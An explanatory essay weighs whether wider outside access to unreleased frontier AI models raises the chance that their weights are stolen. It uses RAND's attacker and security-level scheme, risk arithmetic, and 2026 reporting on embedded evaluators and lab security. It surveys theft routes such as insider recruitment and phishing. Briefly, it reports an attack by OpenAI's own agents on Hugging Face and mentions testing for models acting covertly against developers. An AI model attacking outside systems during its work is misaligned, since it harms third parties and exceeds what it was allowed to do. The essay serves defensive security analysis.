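# Does giving more people access to a frontier AI model raise the risk that its weights are stolen?

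## What is being protected, from whom, and who counts as an access holder?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The companies that build these models, usually called labs, run them on their own servers and may limit the strongest ones to their own staff for weeks or months. Outside researchers who study AI safety want to work with those unreleased models too. One security objection is that every added person gives a thief another way in, and the model is valuable enough to interest foreign intelligence services. The strength of that objection depends on how likely theft already is without the extra people and on what those people can access.

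### Weights, and why anyone would steal them

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model without the developer's limits, which include refusals, monitoring, and accounts that the developer can suspend. Copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission is called exfiltration.

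*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, examined this kind of theft, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND focused on the weights because they are the product of the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that make a model expensive to build. A competitor building an equivalent model needs all three, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs much less, since running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure engineers choose before training, but might work that out from the weights.

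*Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short and admittedly hasty list of motives, includes stripping out a model's safeguards to use it for surveillance or weapons work, and selling it to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee doubts some of the financial motives. A thief without a lab's stock of chips could not undercut the lab's prices, and if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months, a stolen copy of a released model is not worth much more than a free one. An unreleased model could be worth more. If a lab has a system that makes its own AI research five times faster (Banerjee's hypothetical), a lagging country that steals it gets the same boost. The models most worth stealing are therefore largely the ones that outside researchers are asking to see.

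The size of a frontier model's weights gives defenders one physical advantage. The weights take up terabytes, and transferring a single terabyte out of a building takes about 22 hours at a steady 100 megabits a second, so a lab that watches its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing. Size doesn't help a lab that has lost track of how many copies it has. The architecture is much less information, and more people need to know it. As RAND points out, an engineer can leave with it memorized, which no network monitor will detect.

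### RAND's attackers, defences and routes

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop most attacks from the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Typical operations | Security level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security tools |
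| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Fewer people with authorised access to the weights, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data |
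| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | Advanced network isolation, including measures not yet feasible in 2024 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. By RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year. Even they rarely mount OC5 operations. Each class includes the capacities of all lower classes. An employee with a grudge belongs in OC3, but one whom a major state has recruited is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, and SL3 offers no assurance against that.

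RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights becomes a central measure only at SL3.

RAND then lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. A plainer word for an attack vector is a route: any way an attacker could reach the weights. Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion:

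- running unauthorised code on the lab's machines;
- stealing or guessing credentials;
- breaking the system that controls access;
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the data.

The other categories are flaws specific to AI software, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical entry (including a military takeover), compromised suppliers, and human intelligence. RAND's human intelligence category includes bribes and cooperation, extortion, placing candidates in jobs at the target, leverage over the organisation as a whole, and access the organisation has itself approved. Strong security against one category does not protect a lab from the others. The experts broadly agreed that insider threats run through many of the categories, not only human intelligence, and are a significant source of risk.

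For each vector and each attacker class, RAND gives a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) said, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

The score estimates how likely a single operation is to carry out one attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. The chance that a state steals the weights can therefore be lower or higher than the score. Better defences or a long chain of steps lower it, and repeated attempts raise it. For example, five independent attempts at 20 per cent each give a 67 per cent chance that at least one works,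 though attempts against the same defences are seldom fully independent.

The scores are also rounded expert opinion, which RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass." The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They differed widely about human intelligence, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about lower classes. The scores they disagreed on bear most directly on whether a state would recruit an outside researcher.

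### Why the question is live in 2026

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* objects to the gap between the models lab employees can use and those available to everyone else. It reports that in late June 2026 the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price, and that almost no outside safety groups had access to them. The post expected public models to run three to six months behind the best internal ones, and called for "model access parity", meaning that outside researchers should get roughly the access that insiders have. Its argument is mostly about productivity. If AI does a growing share of research, safety researchers with older models fall behind, and the same lag in months sets them back further as progress speeds up.

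Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, wants access for a different purpose. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before release, so a tester who sees only the finished version arrives too late. The paper's example is a July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it traces the attack to behaviour much earlier in development.

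The same incident prompted the September pledges. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic, the lab Amodei runs, to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of evaluators from outside organisations, without waiting for other labs to do so. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied in a post that "we will do the same" (quoted in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

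Nobody had settled what "employee-like" access would mean. A few days later Anthropic conceded, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. In October the company announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture makes sense on RAND's reasoning, since it is the part a person could memorize and take with them.

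OpenAI's version came in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's share as a team of six for four months. Critics thought this fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

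The number of access holders is small for now, but it may grow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI, and the forum post lists candidates for access that range from government institutes and grantmakers to academic labs.

### Three things that "access" can mean

We use "access holder" broadly to mean anyone authorised to use, study or handle the model, whether they are an employee, a contractor or an outside researcher.

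Some access holders only query the model. They send it text and read its output, possibly with the public safeguards switched off, while the weights stay on the lab's servers. This is enough for most of the research uses the forum post discusses.

Others study the model's internals. They may examine its computations as it produces an answer, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own material. One commenter on the post argued that this kind of access matters about as much as the ability to use the model and requires different tools. A lab can supply many of those tools through an interface without handing over the weights.

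Some people hold a copy of the weights or can read the full file. RAND says most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so it recommends interfaces that resist copying. The clearest case of an outsider with a copy is on-premises deployment, RAND's term for a separate organisation running the model on its own machines.

Announcements tend to blur these three kinds of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive access to "model checkpoints". A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from partway through training, so the phrase could describe any of the three. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are more specific. METR will sample from checkpoints, which is querying, and Goodfire will analyse model internals. RAND's advice to reduce the number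 of people with authorised access concerns access *to the weights*. It does not automatically apply to someone who can only send prompts, although different kinds of access open different routes to theft.

### The two claims

The baseline risk, *b*, is the chance that a given attacker steals the weights in a given period through existing routes. The per-person risk, *q*, is the chance that one added access holder opens a route through which that attacker succeeds in the same period. The marginal risk is the rise in the chance of theft that the added people cause, and it depends on both *b* and *q*. It is given in percentage points unless described as a relative rise.

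Those who think the security objection to wider access is weak say that a capable state could steal the weights anyway, by routes that don't involve outside researchers. According to this saturation argument, the baseline risk is already so near certainty that a few more access holders can hardly raise it. People often combine it with weakest-link reasoning, the view that a system is only as secure as its easiest route of attack, so other routes matter little until someone closes that one.

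Those who take the objection seriously are thinking of a lab at the highest security levels, which has already closed the easy routes to theft. They say every added person and route matters at such a lab.

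## How does one more access holder change the chance of theft?

The same arithmetic covers both claims. It uses the baseline risk *b*, the per-person risk *q*, and the number of added people *n*. Suppose for now that *q* is the same for every added person and that each route succeeds or fails independently of the others.

### The basic calculation

An attacker needs only one route to work, so the easiest way to calculate the chance of theft is to find the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one.

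1. The existing routes all fail with probability 1 − *b*.
2. One added person gives the attacker no working route with probability 1 − *q*. For *n* people the probability is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
3. The weights stay safe only if the old routes and the new people all fail the attacker, which has probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.
4. The chance of theft is therefore 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.
5. Subtracting *b* leaves the marginal risk, (1 − *b*)(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

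The added risk of theft in a given period is the chance that at least one new person opens a working route to the weights, multiplied by the chance that the existing routes would have failed. Another route adds no risk if the attacker would have stolen the weights in that period anyway.

When *nq* is small, the marginal risk is close to (1 − *b*)*nq*, because *nq* is close to the chance that at least one of the *n* people opens a route. For 20 people at 0.1 per cent each, *nq* is 2 per cent and the exact chance is 1.98 per cent. The approximation is poor when *nq* is large. For 100 people at 1 per cent each, *nq* is 100 per cent, but the exact chance is 63 per cent.

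Here is what those 20 people do to labs with different baseline risks. The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement.

| Baseline risk | Chance of theft with 20 more people | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 1.0 | 2% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 1.9 | 38% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 196% |

The saturation argument is right about the first row, where 20 researchers barely change the odds. Its opponents are right about the third, where the same 20 researchers raise the risk by more than a third. They disagree about *b*. (The table also holds *q* fixed, although a lab that improves its security would probably lower both.)

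People can also misunderstand each other about a single lab if one means the relative rise in risk and the other means the rise in percentage points. At a baseline of 1 per cent, the newcomers nearly triple the risk and account for about two thirds of the new total. Yet the rise in percentage points is hardly larger than at a baseline of 5 per cent, and it can never exceed *nq*, however secure the lab becomes. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding whether access is worth the risk, because the expected harm is the added chance of theft multiplied by the damage a theft would do. The relative rise matters more to a lab that has promised to keep the risk under some ceiling. If the ceiling is 5 per cent and the lab's risk is already that high, it has to cut the risk by 1.9 points elsewhere before it lets anyone in.

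The saturation argument is also weaker for a model that the lab will release in a month than for one it will hold back for a year. At a steady rate, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success over a year has only about a 17 per cent chance in any one month.

The factor (1 − *b*) also affects the value of closing a route. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther analyse risks of this kind, where a bad event can happen only once and its probability depends on what several parties do. Their examples include airline security, computer networks and vaccination. They focus mainly on incentives. Whether one party benefits from investing in protection depends on what the others do, and under some conditions a change by a few parties can lead the rest to change too.

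The benefit of closing one route to the weights also depends on which other routes are open. Suppose a lab has two independent routes, each with a 90 per cent chance of letting the attacker in, so that the total risk is 99 per cent. Closing either route lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, and then closing the other lowers it by 90. Keeping researchers out therefore does little for a lab that has left many other routes open, but it helps more as the lab closes them.

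### If the attacker takes the easiest route

In strict weakest-link reasoning, the attacker knows how hard each route to the weights is and takes the easiest one. A new access holder therefore raises the chance of theft only if that person is an easier target than every existing route.

Suppose the difficulty of stealing the weights through each access holder is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The lowest difficulty among *n* people is above *t* only if all *n* difficulties are, which has probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Integrating this probability over *t* from 0 to 1 gives the average of the lowest difficulty, 1/(*n* + 1).

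Adding 20 people to a team of 10 lowers the average minimum from 1/11 (0.091) to 1/31 (0.032), which makes the easiest target about 65 per cent easier. Adding 20 people to a lab with 1,000 access holders lowers the minimum by only about 2 per cent. In the basic calculation, by contrast, the size of the existing staff matters only through *b*, so 20 people at 0.1 per cent each add the same risk to a small team as to a large one with the same baseline.

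The 65 per cent figure assumes an even spread between 0 and 1, which is an arbitrary choice. Whatever the spread, if newcomers come from the same pool as everyone else, each person is equally likely to be the easiest target. The chance that the easiest target is one of the 20 newcomers is then 20/30 in the small team and 20/1,020 in the large one. Outside researchers may come from a different pool, vetted more or less strictly than the staff.

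Adding people matters even less when the attacker has routes that don't involve people. Suppose the lab also has a software flaw with a difficulty of 0.02. The attacker will use the flaw unless some person is an easier route. Going from 10 to 30 people now lowers the average difficulty of the easiest route from 0.018 to 0.015, a cut of 17 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the flaw.

These figures measure the effort an attacker needs, not the chance of theft. An easier route changes the outcome only for an attacker who couldn't manage the old one. If an attacker can overcome any difficulty up to *a* on the 0-to-1 scale, they can succeed against a randomly chosen person with probability *a*, and against at least one of *n* people with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. This is the basic formula with *a* in place of *q*.

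The two approaches therefore differ less than they first seem to. A newcomer who is easier to exploit than every existing route saves the attacker money or time, but causes a theft only if every existing route was out of reach, which has probability 1 − *b*. Strict weakest-link reasoning is the special case in which we know exactly what the attacker can do, so *b* is either 0 or 1. Extra people then add no risk if *b* is 1 and account for all of it if *b* is 0.

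### What the economists proved

The weakest-link model comes from the economics of public goods, such as flood protection, which everyone in a group enjoys. Economists had usually assumed that the group gets the sum of its members' contributions. In a 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer proposed other rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to that article, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where X, the amount everybody gets, is the smallest of the individual contributions xᵢ. Under the opposite rule, best shot, everybody gets the largest contribution.

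On Hirshleifer's imaginary island of Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Theory predicts the least free riding under this "weakest-link" rule, because an islander who neglects his dyke floods his own land along with everyone else's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this. People free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the "best-shot" rule, where only the largest contribution counts. This is mildly encouraging for a group whose members all suffer when security fails. But the experiments tested contributions to a shared good, without an attacker looking for the weakest contributor, and an outside researcher may lose much less from a theft than the lab does.

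Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander in the example can build a wall around his whole plot, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two people split a square island, he has to wall three sides instead of two, but his neighbour's neglect can't then flood him. Similarly, a lab can pay to put outside researchers in a separate environment, so that a breach there doesn't expose the weights.

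Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the model to computer systems, which depend on the care of many programmers and administrators. He found that a weakest-link system gets less reliable as the group grows if people's costs and benefits differ, but that group size has no effect if everyone's are the same. The person with the highest cost of care relative to its benefit determines the system's reliability, and a larger group is likely to contain a more extreme case.

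In the basic calculation, by contrast, 20 identical people still add risk, because each is a separate chance of something going wrong. Which calculation is right depends on how thefts happen. Another person adds risk if a fake login page can catch careful people on a bad day, but not if it catches only people who ignore the rules and everyone follows the rules equally well.

Varian also found that, in the weakest-link case, people take enough care if they are liable for falling below a fixed standard. Charging them for the damage when the system fails doesn't generally work. For a lab, this favours holding everyone with the same access to one security standard, whether they are employees or outsiders.

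In both models the weak point stays the same, but in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) it can change from one round to the next. The defender chooses which of several possible attacks to guard against. In each round the attacker picks the cheapest unguarded attack, if it is profitable, and the defender can then guard against it. The attacker knows the cost of each attack, which the defender can only estimate.

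Böhme and Moore work through a case with 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million. Each successful attack loses the defender $25,000. A defender who knew every cost would guard against 11 of the 25 and suffer no attacks, because the other 14 would not have been profitable for the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to decide everything at the start bought 12 defences and suffered attacks in 2.4 per cent of rounds. A defender who could add defences later started with 9 and suffered attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds, but earned a higher return on the money spent, 52.8 per cent compared with 31.2 per cent. Böhme and Moore conclude that waiting to see which attacks come can be rational.

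When British banks replaced signatures with PINs on payment cards, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks had foreseen the fall but not how quickly criminals would shift. This is good evidence that a route of attack can become important without itself changing. A researcher's laptop that no attacker would bother with today may be the best target left after the lab has secured its servers.

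The advice to wait doesn't suit an AI lab well, though. A bank that loses $25,000 learns from the attack and keeps the rest of its money, but by the time a lab learns which route was weakest, the attacker may have a complete copy of the weights, and the lab can't get them back. The attacker in Böhme and Moore's model gives up when the next attack costs more than it brings in, so a state that values a model at hundreds of millions of dollars will find many more routes worth paying for.

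The essay *The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects to treating security as a chain. It argues that properly designed secure systems have spare strength, like planes or bridges, so one broken part doesn't bring them down. Hirshleifer's 1985 note allows for this, since there are rules between the minimum and the sum of all contributions in which the weakest counts most but the stronger ones still count.

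The basic calculation accounts for spare strength through a lower *q*. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over a researcher's account, and a 10 per cent chance of getting from there to the weights. Then *q* is 0.1 per cent. A second layer that stops nine in ten of the remaining attempts would lower it to 0.01 per cent, and 20 people would then add at most 0.2 percentage points to the chance of theft. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect a small *q* at a well-designed lab, but not to treat it as zero.

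### When routes don't fail independently

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the routes are independent, and some aren't, because an attacker's skill affects all of them. Suppose a lab faces one of two equally likely attackers and doesn't know which. The strong one has a baseline chance of 98 per cent of stealing the weights without the new researchers, and a 0.2 per cent chance of stealing them through each researcher. The weak one has a baseline chance of 2 per cent and can't exploit the researchers at all. Averaging these chances gives 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and with those averages the formula gives a rise of 1 percentage point for 20 researchers. Calculating the rise for each attacker separately and then averaging gives 0.04 points, because the attacker who could exploit the researchers would nearly always have succeeded without them.

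The error can also go the other way. If the attacker who is good at recruiting people is bad at hacking, the rise is 1.9 points, even with the same averages. We define *b* and *q* for a given attacker because a single average over hobbyists, criminals and intelligence services can be wrong by a factor of 25.

The new people may also be vulnerable to the same attack. If all 20 researchers would fall for the same trick or none would, the chance that at least one opens a route is 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. But people usually share a weakness because they rely on the same systems, and those systems are an additional route. Twenty researchers at one institute, for example, probably have the same email provider and IT department.

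Suppose those shared systems give the attacker a 1 per cent chance of success, on top of the 0.1 per cent for each person. At a baseline of 5 per cent, admitting the whole group raises the risk by 2.8 percentage points. The institute's shared systems add about one of those points, however few people it sends, and each researcher adds about 0.09. If the lab instead admits one researcher from each of 20 such institutes, the risk rises by 18.8 points. These inputs are invented, but the gap is large enough that a lab should probably count organisations as well as people.

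### When the number of people changes the risk per person

A constant *q* means that the twentieth person is as risky as the first. The closest debate concerns nuclear plants, where the United States rushed to add guards after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could mean less security for three reasons: a single failure, such as a traitor among the guards, can undo the whole force; each guard may slack off because others are watching; and people who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three reasons. That shows the mechanisms are coherent, but a simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses can't show how strong they are at a real plant.

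Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on how strongly each added guard weakens the others. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each further guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so the force becomes useless at six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard *multiplies* everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then does far better at its peak and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it reaches almost full effectiveness and stays there at any plausible size. There were no public data to show which assumption was right. Bunn thought that reasoning from first principles couldn't settle the question, and proposed using the results of mock attacks on real plants.

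Most of the argument about fighting off an assault doesn't apply to researchers, because they aren't guards. Two of Bunn's points still apply. The first is that hiring in a hurry can mean weaker background checks. He cites interviews suggesting this happened at some American plants under pressure to expand. A lab that admits many outsiders quickly might therefore raise *q* along with *n*, in which case the basic formula would understate the risk.

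He also argues that members of a larger group can watch each other. With enough people, a site can require two to be present for any critical task, as is routine with nuclear weapons. If each of 20 people independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of working for the attacker, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent, while the chance that at least two do is about 0.02 per cent, a hundred times lower. Real accomplices are seldom independent, since one can recruit another, so the true benefit would be smaller. Still, a lab that enforces the rule can add people without adding much risk.

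### When the attacker chooses whom to approach

The basic formula assumes that the attacker tries everyone with access, which is roughly right for some routes. Sending a fake login page to 1,020 people takes hardly more effort than sending it to 1,000, and a researcher who decides to leak or sell something can do so without being approached by an attacker. For these routes, each extra person adds a chance of theft without lowering the chance of theft through anyone else.

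Recruiting a spy is slower, because an intelligence service has to find a candidate, study them and make an approach that might expose the operation. Suppose it has time for three approaches in the period. If everyone is equally hard to recruit, giving 20 more people access doesn't change the chance of a successful recruitment, because the service still makes only three approaches. The formula would overstate the risk by counting 20 extra chances that the service has no time to use.

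If some people are more vulnerable than others and the service can tell who they are, newcomers matter when they displace someone from the three most vulnerable people. When 20 newcomers from the same pool join a group of 10, they fill two of those three places on average. When they join a group of 1,000, they fill 0.06. So the risk that newcomers add through targeted recruitment depends on how many people the service could already choose from, in a way that the risk they add through mass phishing doesn't.

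The number of attempts an attacker makes depends in turn on how much the weights are worth to it. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if its costs are high relative to the prize and the defender's are low relative to the loss. When the ratios are reversed, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to do everything it can. A state that badly wants a model would be in the second position, and might make a fourth or fifth approach. RAND observes that even the most capable states rarely mount their top-priority operations, which suggests that the number of attempts is still limited. Each failed approach also carries a risk for the attacker that the formula leaves out, because an honest researcher can report it and the lab can start looking for the others.

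## Could a state steal a leading lab's weights today?

The saturation argument holds only if the baseline risk of theft is close to 100 per cent, so it isn't enough to show that a state could plausibly succeed. A 30 per cent chance that a state steals the weights would be alarming, but new access holders would still add 70 per cent of the risk they'd add if the weights couldn't be stolen any other way.

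### What the labs say they can resist

Anthropic is the most specific. Its policy has set out which attackers its current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), should stop. Anthropic narrowed that list in May 2025. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The policy at the time defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, so the protections were not required to stop an engineer with that access even if no state was involved.

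Anthropic said something similar in a risk report in August 2026. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new "zero-days" (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. Its admission about its own security is good evidence, but its claim about rivals is weaker because it presumably can't inspect their systems.

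Still, leaving an attacker out of scope means only that a company doesn't promise it can stop them. Anthropic has defences that would hinder a state. ai.rud.is lists ten, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. RAND's scale adds hardware limits on outgoing data only at SL4, so a lab can fall short of a level overall and still make one step of a theft hard. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

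The policy behind these protections, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), treats defence against states largely as a matter for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations alone, because if one developer paused to build defences while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to run "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

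OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their protections to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds measures to secure the weights in eleven, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's framework requires "appropriate security controls" during development for a model that reaches a threshold called High. Google DeepMind's sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These thresholds determine when security has to improve, but they don't establish whether it would stop a state today.

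OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to a November 2026 story carried by The Indian Express. She didn't claim that the defences would stop all of them.

### How outsiders rate the labs

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times also had a named source, Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that the two are "not even fully" at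 SL3, which she considers well below what a lab needs against a state like China.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site. This is a fair complaint about the assessments' precision, but an outside assessor can miss weaknesses as well as defences. Anthropic also concedes in its own August report that its protections fall short against sophisticated state attacks.

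Older estimates are similar. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, put most labs between SL2 and SL3, which he called an informed guess. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, had met insiders from the leading labs and found "pitiful" defences against espionage at some of them. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes security at the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

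None of these people rates a leading lab at SL4. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them had only a partial view and some may have relied on each other's work. But a lab with a higher rating would have good reason to publicise it.

An SL3 rating doesn't give a value for *b*, though. It gives no assurance of security against states, and a lab without that assurance might lose its weights to 30 per cent of serious state operations or to 95 per cent. The rating may also overstate the labs' security, because RAND defined its levels in 2024 and AI has since made attackers more capable. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects model capabilities to improve faster than defences.

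### What OpenAI's staff warned about

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that some employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. These employees thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn sensitive details of the company's technology with relative ease.

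Their complaints were mostly about code and research notes. OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects they didn't work on. Its density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where many people could find it. Three of the sources added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified those tools, and the changes were not always checked.

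Some outsiders have broken into OpenAI's systems. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the code repository. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in a conference room.

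If three researchers with a commercial AI model can reach a lab's code, an intelligence service very probably can. But OpenAI says that the repository doesn't contain the weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The break-ins are therefore strong evidence that a state could complete the early steps of a theft, but weak evidence that it could complete the last ones. Even if a state were certain to get onto the internal network, the baseline risk *b* would be 40 per cent if it had a 40 per cent chance of then reaching the weights and copying terabytes of data out before anyone stopped it.

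The complaints may also be out of date. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. One source said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of a new security initiative, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. The move suggests OpenAI didn't think its defences were good enough, but the work should improve them.

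### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The security experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study disagreed about whether defences could stop a state. Some thought that the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, including states. Others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

On the optimistic view, a lab that had fully reached SL3 would have a baseline risk near zero, so the saturation argument would fail for that lab. But a lab that is "not even fully" at SL3 can't assume its risk is that low, because the gaps in its security may be all an attacker needs.

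The pessimistic view supports the saturation argument, but it also weakens the case for labs to spend heavily on security. If nothing hinders a top-priority operation, *b* stays near 100 per cent even at a lab with the best defences anyone can build, and keeping researchers out achieves almost nothing there either. Most people who worry about theft by states hold a less extreme view. They believe that such operations beat today's defences but that much better defences would stop many of them.

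Past thefts give the pessimists some support. Ladish describes how China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property. The attackers started with less secure companies among the many involved in the project and used that access to reach others. A lab also depends on outside suppliers, including the companies that run its computing and write much of its software. But the F-35 case is famous because the theft worked, and nobody has a comparable list of state operations that failed. Such examples therefore show what states can do, but not how often they succeed.

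### What the absence of a confirmed theft shows

No publicly confirmed case of weight theft was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The security incidents that became public in 2026 don't clearly change that, because as far as anyone has confirmed, they were thefts of access and information. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks, but according to ai.rud.is nobody accessed the weights. In late October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and read Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

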